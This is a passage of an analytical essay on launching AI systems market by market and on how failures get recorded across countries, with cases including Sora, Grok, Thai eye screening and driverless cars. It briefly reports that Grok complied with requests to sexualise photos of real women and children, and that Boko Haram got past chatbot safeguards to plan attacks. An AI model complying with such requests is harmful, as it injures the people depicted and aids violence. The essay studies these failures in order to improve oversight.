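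*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020, and found the system 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight. About a third of the patients were referred, but this figure combines referrals for ungradable images with those for disease and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many patients were referred because the system rejected their images.

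The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported similar difficulties with AI eye screening in the United States, where primary care staff at Temple University's health system struggled to take usable pictures. The failure therefore seems to arise in busy general clinics with inexperienced photographers, which exist in both countries, and not from anything specific to Thailand. An American launch confined to eye hospitals would probably have missed it, whereas one that included family doctors might have caught it. The country matters here only so far as it determines which kinds of clinic take part.

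Regulation did affect the launch order. Google's system had a CE mark, the European approval for medical devices, which also covered Thailand, but it was still awaiting approval in the United States. This raises, a little, the worry that companies try out systems where the rules allow it. But Thailand also had an acute shortage of specialists, the patients had agreed to careful observation, and specialists reread every image as a precaution. If a system's failures are going to appear first in a middle-income country, these conditions make for a fairly responsible launch.

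### People harmed where nobody can use the system

A system can also harm people in countries where it is not available. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, with an app on 30 September 2025. The app was at first open only to invited users in the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder (2025). These users quickly made videos that resembled Japanese animation and games.

Japan's government reacted within a week, on 6 October. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) reported that the Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI to prevent copyright infringement. On 27 October CODA, an association that promotes Japanese films, music and games abroad and fights piracy, wrote to OpenAI on behalf of its member companies. CODA said that a large portion of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese content, and asked OpenAI not to train on members' works without permission.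 OpenAI had reportedly offered to let rights holders opt out, but CODA argued that Japanese law generally requires permission beforehand.

Two days later the app opened in Japan and South Korea, as BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025) reported. So the government had complained 23 days before anyone in Japan could officially use it.

CODA wrote in its letter that copying works for training "may constitute copyright infringement", which is one side's claim rather than a court's finding. The resemblance itself is less in doubt. Cartoon Brew reported that OpenAI retreated from its opt-out plan, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on "how deep the connection between users and Japanese content is". *Sora UK 2026* (Gray, 2026) reports that OpenAI closed Sora worldwide in 2026.

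In this case, the users were in North America, but the people who said they had been harmed were in Japan. Counting exposure by where users were would have put Japan's at zero in early October and led one to expect no failures there. For this kind of harm, exposure must be counted by the people and works that appear in a system's output, wherever its users live. A provider that looks only at users will think it has postponed all its risks in Japan, when it has postponed only those that depend on having users there.

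Few groups outside a launch market are as easy to hear as Japan's rights holders, who had an association, a minister and famous characters. Personal agents could spread the same type of harm more widely. If an American's dot had sent a wrong order to a supplier in Munich in October 2026, the supplier would have borne part of the cost even though German consumers could not yet use dots.

### Harms that need large numbers or more time

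Some failures are so rare or so slow to appear that a short first stage would miss them wherever the provider ran it.

Rare failures are a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that an assistant gives fatal advice once in every 10 million conversations and that these cases occur independently. The probability of at least one such case in *n* conversations is:

**1 − e^(−n / 10,000,000)**

If a failure occurs about once in 10 million conversations, the provider has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case in the first million. It needs about 30 million conversations to raise that chance to 95%. In general, for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in N uses, a launch stage needs about 3N uses.

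Rare failures can appear quickly in a single country if the launch is large. If each of Muse's first 10 million account holders used it once a day (an invented rate), a failure that happens once in 10 million uses would occur about once a day. A waitlist of 10,000 people using a product at the same rate would take almost three years to reach 10 million uses.

Adding users does not make slow-developing harms appear sooner. When Muse reaches the EU after 90 days, nobody in North America outside a test will have used it for longer than that, and most users will have used it for less. If a user becomes dependent on an agent over six months, the first stage is too short to show a complete case. An agent might also cancel a home insurance policy by mistake, and the owner might not find out until a pipe bursts the following winter. Some failures can occur only at particular times, and Muse's first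 90 days include the American midterm elections but not the spring tax season.

The lawsuits against OpenAI suggest how long serious problems can remain unsettled, even in a provider's home market. By October 2026, nearly four years after Americans began using ChatGPT in November 2022, at least eight US states were suing the company, according to Japan Today's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt others or take their own lives. ChatGPT's first two months could not have provided enough evidence for such a case, but the delay doesn't measure how long the harm took to develop, because gathering evidence and taking legal action also take time.

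Holding the first stage in Germany instead of the United States would not have solved this problem. A longer first stage would help, but it would also delay a useful product for everyone else.

### Do general models fail alike everywhere?

A provider might reply that this exaggerates the importance of place, because one model with the same weights and training serves the whole world. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises that its rules apply wherever its models run, and that adapting ChatGPT to a country may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If so, the failures observed in Ohio are representative of those in Portugal.

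A failure that depends only on the model and the wording of the request will turn up in any large market. If a model gets a sum wrong, invents a reference or agrees with a user's mistake when asked in English in Denver, it will do the same in Dublin. American data are therefore good evidence about these failures, and Europeans benefit from a later launch if the provider fixes them first.

Many failures that come from how people use chatbots can probably appear before a system reaches other countries. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes research in which chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but less than 35% when real people asked for help. The article attributes the drop to how the volunteers prompted the chatbots. People leave out symptoms in every country, so this problem should appear in the first market, wherever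 that is.

But a system that behaves the same way everywhere can still fail only in some places. A chatbot that told every user to dial 911 would fail most people outside North America. Google's eye-screening system ran into trouble in Thailand because it applied the same standard to every image. Japanese rights holders' objections to Sora did not depend on it behaving differently in Japan.

The models' behaviour also varies somewhat. The language tests found differences of several percentage points or more between languages on the same prompts. OpenAI's promise is a rule for how its models should behave, not a measurement of how they do, and it allows exceptions. ChatGPT may leave out content where local law requires it, as long as it tells the user, and OpenAI is testing a version for students in Estonia that includes the local curriculum. Each local addition introduces a possible failure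 that the American version did not have.

### A health assistant withheld from Europe

Suppose a provider offers a health assistant in the United States for six months, but not in the UK or the rest of Europe. The assistant reads medical records that users have connected. This section reasons about what the data from those six months could contain, and does not report findings from a real product.

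| Failure | Could it occur in the American stage? |
|---|---|
| Approves ibuprofen for someone on warfarin | Yes |
| Ignores a symptom that the user mentions only in passing | Yes |
| Misses a side effect of a drug sold only in Europe | Very rarely |
| Confuses American and British blood sugar units | Rarely |
| Misreads a connected medical record from Germany | No |
| Sends a Dutch patient to the wrong service at night | Hardly ever |
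| Contributes to harm that takes a year to appear | Not within six months, in any country |

Warfarin works the same way in Americans and Europeans, so the American stage could reveal most of what the provider needs to know about that mistake. But German doctors also widely prescribe metamizole, a painkiller that the United States took off the market in the 1970s because in rare cases it destroys the white blood cells that fight infection. An early sign can be a sore throat with fever. Advice to rest and drink plenty would be reasonable for most Americans with a sore throat, but a German with these symptoms who takes metamizole needs an urgent blood test. American data would contain almost no conversations in which this difference mattered, apart from a few with immigrants and travellers.

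If one in 100,000 German conversations involved this mistake, a million of them would produce about ten cases. A million American conversations might produce none, and the provider could take this as evidence that its assistant handles sore throats well.

The American data would also contain failures that Europeans will rarely or never experience. For example, the assistant might tell someone that their insurance covers a scan when it doesn't, which could leave an American with a bill for thousands of dollars. In a country where the public health service pays for the scan, the same mistake wouldn't leave the patient with that bill. A simple count of failures from the American stage could therefore overstate some risks in Europe and leave out others.

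Europeans could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their health while ChatGPT Health was unavailable to them, and some will have asked about metamizole or uploaded a hospital letter. A provider in this position may already have a good deal of evidence about European medicines and units. But it lacks evidence about what the new product adds, such as how the assistant behaves when it has a patient's whole German medical history and the patient assumes it has read every page.

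## Which failures happen in the first markets but go unrecorded?

A health assistant launched in the United States will fail some Americans, and most of those failures will probably never reach an incident database. The recorded share of failures depends on the kind of harm, the language, how well known the company is, and local law. Hardly anyone has measured this share for AI, but the process by which failures get recorded is well documented, and it gives a fair idea of which ones go unrecorded.

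### What news-based databases pick up

The OECD's monitor draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, about 10 and about 30. The monitor cannot record a failure that no outlet covers or whose coverage never mentions AI.

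Before November 2024, according to the OECD, the monitor used a model that read English articles and looked for a sentence linking two named things in an AI incident, such as Tesla and its driving software Autopilot. The model recognised 90% of the incident sentences in its test set. That figure covers only failures that a journalist had already written about, so it does not measure the share of all failures that were recorded. An article saying that "a chatbot" had misled "a patient" names neither the product nor the person, so the old method would probably have missed it. The OECD is now reprocessing the older entries.

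The contents of the AI Incident Database depend heavily on what a few people read. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents it held in March 2025. Most contributors had submitted a single report, while a handful had submitted hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) examined the database's sources when it held about 450 incidents and found that most were general news outlets, such as the *New York Times* and the BBC, or technology outlets, such as *Wired*.

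Every report in the database was in English until August 2022. The database then began accepting reports in 133 languages and translating them by machine, as *Multilingual Incident Reporting* (McGregor and Varela, 2022) announced. This removed a barrier, but someone still has to submit a report in a language such as Hausa for the database to include it.

Much of the record concerns well-known American companies and events in the United States. In figures that Agarwal and Nene published in January 2025, Tesla, Facebook and Google were the most frequent deployers in the AI Incident Database. In the AIAAIC database, 46.9% of incidents were in the United States, against 6.5% in the United Kingdom and 5.9% in China. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures to American investors, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking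 companies. This is plausible, but the counts alone don't prove it, because large companies also have the most users and would head the list even if journalists covered every failure equally.

Slow harms are harder to find than sudden ones. A teenager who gradually stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company has been harmed, but not on any particular day. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from three public databases. It cautions that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that someone could report. All the accounts came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none came from a child.

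Whether a failure gets reported also depends on its novelty. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, public attention raises the number of reports in the AI Incident Database, while routine use makes each failure less newsworthy and so increases under-reporting. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. This could distort comparisons between early and late markets. The first agent to book a family into the wrong hotel may make the news in America, but a European newspaper could well ignore the same mistake a year later. It might still report the mistake, however, if its editors treat the first case in their own country as a new story.

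### Newspapers in different countries notice different risks

A provider could assume that news-based records were skewed in the same direction in every market if newspapers everywhere had the same interests. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) comes close to testing whether they do. It uses online articles in English from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and sorted the effects into seven categories of risk.

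The share of articles differed significantly between countries in six of the seven categories, all except privacy and security. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles, 28.9% of Indian ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious people appeared in 38.6% of Australian articles and 31.1% of American ones. The share covering discrimination and toxic content ranged from 15.5% in India to 25.9% in Israel.

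Human-computer interaction, which includes relying too much on an AI system and using it unsafely, was the least covered category overall, at 9.3%. An example is a man who takes ibuprofen with warfarin because a chatbot said it was safe. If newspapers rarely report this type of harm, news-based databases will contain few of a health assistant's typical failures, even when those failures are common.

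The study measures what journalists write about, which includes predictions and opinions as well as failures. South African newspapers may cover inequality more because AI worsens it more there, or because inequality is a bigger subject there generally. The sample is also skewed toward American outlets, which supplied 7,893 of the articles, nearly two thirds. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the pages they wanted, partly because of paywalls. The sample has no articles in Hindi, Zulu or Hebrew, so the study can't show what readers of those languages learn about AI. Still, it is good evidence that the choice of first market affects which kinds of failure the press is likely to notice.

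### Africa's share of the records

African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026 (Iradukunda, 2026, *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*). Both shares look small for a continent of more than 1.5 billion people, close to a fifth of humanity.

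Population is the wrong yardstick, though. People who never encounter an AI system can't be harmed by its mistakes, and a continent with a fifth of the world's people and a twentieth of its AI use should, other things being equal, produce about a twentieth of the incidents. The identity between incidents, exposure, failure rate and recorded share gives the right comparison:

**share of incidents ÷ share of use = (local failure rate × local recorded share) ÷ (world average of the same product)**

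Suppose that Africa accounts for 4% of the world's AI use, an invented figure. The ratio of its share of entries to its share of use would then be about 1 for the AI Incident Database, which would suggest no shortage of African entries, and about 0.3 for the OECD monitor. If Africa's share of use were 10%, the ratios would be about 0.4 and 0.13. Whether the records look fair or badly incomplete therefore depends on Africa's share of use, which nobody has established for all the systems these databases cover. That share also has to count people who are exposed to AI through other people's use, as in the Sora case.

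African failures could be under-recorded even if the ratio were 1, because AI systems may fail more often per use in Africa. For some kinds of request, the tests found more unacceptable answers in Swahili than in English. If AI systems failed Africans at twice the world average rate per use, a ratio of 1 would mean that the share of African failures recorded was half the world average.

Both databases cover the same continent over the same months, so exposure and failures were the same for both. The threefold gap between them must come from how they find, define and count incidents, in Africa or elsewhere. One likely reason is that the AI Incident Database scans African news sources and fact-checking services, according to Iradukunda, while the OECD monitor draws on what the OECD calls reputable international news outlets.

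Most of the African entries concern deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda suggests these dominate because they are easy to discover, while diffuse harms and harms inside less visible institutions go unseen. A forged video of a president circulates in public, but if software wrongly refuses a farmer a loan, only the farmer and the lender may know about the refusal, and perhaps neither knows the software was wrong.

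Some failures become public only because someone investigates them. Iradukunda recounts that a report in July 2026 revealed that the terrorist group Boko Haram had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to plan attacks and fix problems with weapons. Neither the users nor the victims were likely to submit this to a database. The finding matters for other countries too, because the models are available worldwide, and it came from a region where the share of failures that get recorded is probably low.

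### How law turns a failure into a record

An authority that can investigate or punish a failure creates a file on it. In March 2023, for example, a ChatGPT bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI disclosed the bug, which was not specific to Italy. At the end of the month, Italy's data protection authority cited the breach, among other complaints, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy until late April.

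The authority could act because the GDPR covers personal data, and the same law generally gives companies 72 hours to notify a regulator of a breach. If its chatbot had given Italian users dangerous medical advice, OpenAI would have had no comparable duty to report it. Early official records from Europe are likely to overrepresent privacy failures, because privacy was the subject on which regulators had powers.

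The AI Act extends such powers to more types of harm. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit, to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report any serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. Providers normally have at most 15 days to report after they, or in some cases the organisation using the system, learn of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty to report depends on a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so an incident can go unreported because a doctor never asked where a patient got the idea.

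Articles 72 and 73 currently have little to apply to. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The postponement does not name Articles 72 and 73, but it covers the section that determines which systems are high-risk. Without that section, it is hard to see whom the reporting duty binds.

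The transition rules contain another gap. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the Act's requirements begin to apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A provider could therefore avoid the duty to report by launching in the EU before the deadline and not significantly changing the design, though AI products change so often that few may stay exempt for long.

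The amendment also changed who receives some reports. If the same company built both the model and the high-risk system, or the system is part of a very large online platform, the report usually goes to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows that the AI Office must then inform the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a system from a provider based in Ireland harms somebody in Slovakia, this provision only requires the AI Office to inform Ireland.

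Article 55, already in force, separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form follows the code of practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply. The code also calls for providers to monitor their models after launch, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the code nor Article 72 specifies how to analyse the resulting data.

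Article 55 does not specify where an incident must happen. On one reading, a provider would have to report a death in Ohio if the model involved was also on the EU market. This would partly make up for staged deployment, since a product withheld from Europe often runs on a model that Europeans can already use. The AI Office could learn about American failures before the product launched in Europe, even if the European public didn't.

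California's frontier AI law, SB 53, imposes a narrower duty. Developers must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. The law's definition of an incident, like Article 55's, does not depend on where the harm occurs.

| Duty | Who reports | What they report | Where the failure must occur | Position in December 2026 |
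|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | In the EU | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Not specified | In force |
| California, SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | Not specified | In force |

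If the man on warfarin has a serious bleed in Los Angeles after following a chatbot's advice, SB 53 requires no report, because one patient's bleed does not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. In Lyon, Article 73 would require a report only after the postponed rules apply, and only if the chatbot counted as high-risk. Article 55 might cover his case in either city, if the model is powerful enough and the company finds out what happened to him.

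Few duties of this kind exist elsewhere. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific ones only in the EU, California and New York, and New York's law takes effect in 2027. Their list leaves out the Chinese rule on illegal content that Wei and Heim count. India, where OpenAI first sold its cheaper subscription, had no general AI law and no clear plan for one in September 2025, according to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025).

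A stricter reporting law can raise the share of failures that are recorded without adding any entries to a public database, because authorities do not have to publish the reports they receive.

### Why a strict market can look more dangerous

Suppose an assistant fails once in 10,000 uses everywhere. People use it 10 million times in a lenient market, where 2% of failures become incidents, and 1 million times in a strict market, where 40% do. These figures are invented.

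| | Lenient market | Strict market |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 100 |
| Recorded share | 2% | 40% |
| Incidents | 20 | 40 |
| Incidents per million uses | 2 | 40 |
| Unrecorded failures | 980 | 60 |

The assistant is equally safe in both markets, but incidents per use look 20 times higher in the strict one. Dividing by exposure is usually the right correction for a raw count, but here it makes the comparison worse, since the raw counts differ only by a factor of two.

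The order of launches also makes the record misleading. If the provider launches in the lenient market first, the early record contains 20 incidents from 10 million uses. A reader who assumed these were all the failures would estimate a failure rate of 1 in 500,000, one-fiftieth of the true rate. When the strict market opens, total recorded incidents rise from 20 to 60, while total failures rise by only a tenth. The public would think a safe product had become dangerous when it reached the strict market, and the provider could blame that market's rules or users.

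Lenient rules can thus increase exposure, because providers launch sooner and more widely. They can also reduce the share of failures that anyone records. Both effects concentrate unrecorded failures in the lenient market. In the example, that market has about 91% of all failures but only a third of the recorded incidents.

But a country with lenient launch rules can still record failures well. Although the United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, it has a large English-language press, lawyers who can make a company hand over internal documents, and state attorneys general who sue. Almost half the incidents in AIAAIC's database were American. If a chatbot launches first in the United States, public databases may well record a larger share of its failures there than in most of the countries where it launches later. The two-market example is more worrying for a pilot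 in a country with light regulation, little press coverage of AI and few ways to sue. The evidence that chatbots and agents are piloted in such countries is weak.

### One failure of Grok in six jurisdictions

The effect of recording is easier to isolate when the same failure occurs in many countries at once. A case involving Grok came close to this. Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and some children so that they appeared in underwear or less. Grok often complied, and it was available in most of the world. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days.

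| Jurisdiction | An early official action | Date in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | The technology ministry demanded an account from X within 72 hours | 2 |
| Indonesia | The government blocked Grok | 10 |
| Malaysia | The regulator blocked Grok | 11 |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation | 12 |
| California | The attorney general opened an investigation | 14 |
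| EU | The European Commission opened formal proceedings | 26 |

The dates reflect each authority's powers and how quickly it could use them. Indonesia could order a block within days, while the Commission needed a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. These actions do not establish that Grok harmed Indians before Europeans, or that Indonesia had the most victims, because none of them measured how many images showed people from the country concerned. A woman whose government did nothing could have found the same kind of picture of herself online, and there would be no official record of it.

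The AI Incident Database counts events, so an enormous number of images can end up as one entry or a few. A case with millions of victims could then count the same as a case with one.

After the protests, X said in mid-January that it would block such edits of real people in places where they are illegal. From then on, a lack of new recorded cases in a country could mean either that the feature was blocked there or that nobody was recording its misuse. The early weeks, when Grok behaved much the same everywhere, are therefore better for comparing how countries record a failure.

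European law became more specific on 2 December 2026, when the AI Act began to ban AI systems meant to create sexual images of people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's amending text mentions tracking and reporting misuse as a possible safeguard for providers that keep control of their systems. If providers adopt these measures, Europe will probably record more of these failures, even if fewer occur.

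### How low can a recorded share be?

For most AI harms, the recorded share is unknown because measuring it requires a separate count of the failures. Such counts exist for drug side effects. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to regulators, and researchers have compared these voluntary reports with the number of side effects found by more thorough means, such as reviewing medical records. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median study found that 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

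When 6% of side effects are recorded, each report stands for about 17 of them. Most serious side effects went unreported too. Among general practice studies that compared serious side effects with all side effects, the median under-reporting was 80% for serious ones and 95% overall.

These figures are old, depend on how each study counted side effects, and do not transfer directly to AI. But drug safety has advantages that AI lacks. Its reporting systems have existed for decades, doctors know that drugs have side effects, and a patient's record usually names the drug, while it seldom names a chatbot. Unless providers look for harm in their own logs, ordinary people are unlikely to report a larger share of AI failures than doctors report of side effects.

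A high share of failures can be recorded when they leave physical evidence and several people have reason to report them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation authorities learn of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. One central system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff account for 7%.

The measured share of events that get reported ranges from a few percent for side effects to over 90% for wildlife strikes. The 2% and 40% in the two-market example are within or close to this range, and a twentyfold difference between markets is plausible if one relies on voluntary reports and the other requires them. The share for driverless car crashes should be closer to that for wildlife strikes than to that for side effects, since a crash leaves damage and American rules require operators to report it.

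## What did launching driverless cars city by city reveal?

Driverless cars are the best-measured case of launching an AI system place by place, because companies must report crashes and also count the miles their cars drive. One company moved its tests to a state with looser rules within days of a dispute with a stricter state. Similar examples are hard to find among chatbots and agents.

### Uber's move to Arizona

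In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California demanded. Uber argued that it didn't need one because a safety driver was always in the car (Fortune, 2016). California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. A day later Uber sent its cars by truck to Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*, 2016). Uber said it was "excited to have the support of Governor Ducey" (CNNMoney, *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock*, 2016).

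The dispute explains why the cars left California, but it is weaker evidence of why they went to Arizona, since Uber already had operations there, according to Fortune. A spokesman declined to say whether Uber had planned the tests before the dispute.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard once a collision was imminent, and relied on the human operator instead. The operator was looking down towards her phone,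 and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking and reduced the crew from two people to one.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the victim's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors.

It is far from certain that California's permit would have saved her life. California required companies to train their operators, test in controlled conditions first and have someone actively monitoring the car. Uber's operator had been trained and was already supposed to be watching the road. The NTSB also noted that nobody had comprehensively studied whether state rules like these make testing safer.

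The difference in what each state recorded is much clearer. California required companies to report crashes and submit an annual count of disengagements, times when the operator or the system switches off automated driving. If a car had an operator in it, Arizona required nothing more of the company than it did of ordinary motorists. Any state would have recorded the death in Tempe. But if Uber's cars had misjudged pedestrians in Arizona before then and the operators had braked in time, Uber would not have had to tell any official there.

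Arizona suspended Uber's tests after the crash but left its rules for other companies unchanged, and the NTSB warned in November 2019 that those companies could still test as Uber had. The crash had more effect in Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested. Officials there told the NTSB that it significantly influenced their July 2018 guidance. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two operators in each car and drove at no more than 25 mph. So a later stage of testing did benefit from an earlier failure, as defenders of staged launches would hope, but only after someone had died.

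### Crash reports without miles

A comparison of official crash reports from Arizona and California in those years would mostly have reflected the difference in reporting rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reduced this problem in 2021 by ordering companies to report crashes of automated vehicles in every state. At first, they had to report any crash that caused property damage, however slight.

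An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed the reporting rule for crashes without injuries. Companies must still report crashes that cause more than $1,000 in damage. Below that amount, they must report only if the crash involved a single vehicle or if their own car struck something. As a result, a minor crash in which another vehicle hits a driverless car may go unreported.

Waymo (2025), the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, explained in its release notes that this asymmetry made it impossible to compare its minor crashes with those of human drivers, because no human data follow the same rule, so it dropped the comparison. A fall in federal crash reports after June 2025 would therefore be poor evidence that the cars had improved. The amendment should not affect comparisons of injury crashes, which companies must report as before.

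Data on human drivers also differ between states. According to Waymo's notes, police records in California systematically miss crashes that damage only property. Human drivers there therefore seem to have fewer of these crashes than drivers elsewhere, which makes driverless cars look worse by comparison.

The data collected under the federal order also doesn't include miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses the federal reports from every company that files them to compare the types of crashes driverless cars and human drivers have. Without mileage, it can show that a type makes up a larger share of one group's crashes than of the other's, but not that it happens more often per mile.

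California also collected mileage, which allowed a more informative comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared two driverless services in San Francisco, Waymo and Cruise, with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise's crashed considerably more often. The exact rates are uncertain because Cruise had driven only about three quarters of a million miles without a driver and Waymo about a million. But the two companies got opposite results in the same city, with the same weather and regulators, so one company's good record is weak evidence about another's cars.

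### Where Waymo went first

Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in the Phoenix area in 2020, in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, and in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. Waymo publishes the safety figures below on its website. They run through June 2026 and count crashes in which anyone was reported injured, regardless of who was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
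|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

State law is probably part of the reason Phoenix got driverless cars first. From March 2018, Arizona let a company run cars with nobody inside once it had sent the state a written statement that the cars met a few basic conditions. The state had no process for checking the statement. California required a permit for each stage, from tests with an operator to public service. In 2019, Waymo was the only company with a California permit for driverless tests, and the NTSB reported that Waymo had not yet begun them.

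But Phoenix also has dry weather and wide, straight roads, which make driving easier for a new system. Law, weather and roads all favoured Phoenix, so the launch order alone can't show how much each mattered.

Waymo's next two cities were both in California, despite the state's strict rules, and California accounts for 55% of the miles in the table. Most of the evidence on Waymo's safety therefore comes from the state that drove Uber's tests away. All five areas have mild winters. Waymo says none of its cities gets appreciable snow, so neither its data nor the human benchmark covers snowy driving.

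### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Across the five areas, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than the benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. These percentages depend as much on the benchmark as on the cars, and Waymo builds the benchmark in several steps.

1. It takes police records of crashed passenger vehicles from the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways.
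2. It divides the number of crashed vehicles by the miles that people drove there. Counting vehicles matters because a collision between two human drivers puts two cars in the human data, whereas a collision between Waymo and a human puts only one car in Waymo's.
3. For injury crashes, it adds an allowance for those that the police never hear about, which NHTSA puts at 32%.
4. It adjusts for where within each city its cars drive.
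5. It averages the cities in proportion to its own mileage.

The fourth step needs more explanation. Taxis go where the passengers are, which tends to be in dense districts where people crash more often. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, therefore developed a method that divides the map into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's share of miles there:

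**adjusted benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)**

Suppose that people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. The ordinary city average is 3. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown, the adjusted benchmark is 5. A Waymo rate of 1 would then be a reduction of 80% rather than 67%. (These figures are invented.)

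The adjustment Waymo introduced in October 2024 raised the benchmark for injury crashes by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. It raised the benchmark by 22% for crashes reported to the police and by 18% for those in which an airbag inflated. All of these changes made Waymo look better, but they are sound because a taxi that operates downtown should be compared with people driving downtown. Waymo also publishes the mileage for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

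Removing the two corrections shows how much they change the headline figure. The estimates below assume that the adjustment for location was as large in 2026 as in 2024, and that the correction for unreported crashes divides the police figure by 0.68.

| Benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| With both corrections | 82% |
| Without the adjustment for location | about 77% |
| Without the allowance for unreported crashes | about 74% |
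| Without either | about 66% |

Even the harshest version leaves a large reduction. It would also be unfair to Waymo, because a much larger share of injury crashes gets recorded for its cars than for human drivers. The cars' sensors detect collisions and federal rules require the company to report them, so Waymo considers it highly unlikely that any injury crash is missing from its figures.

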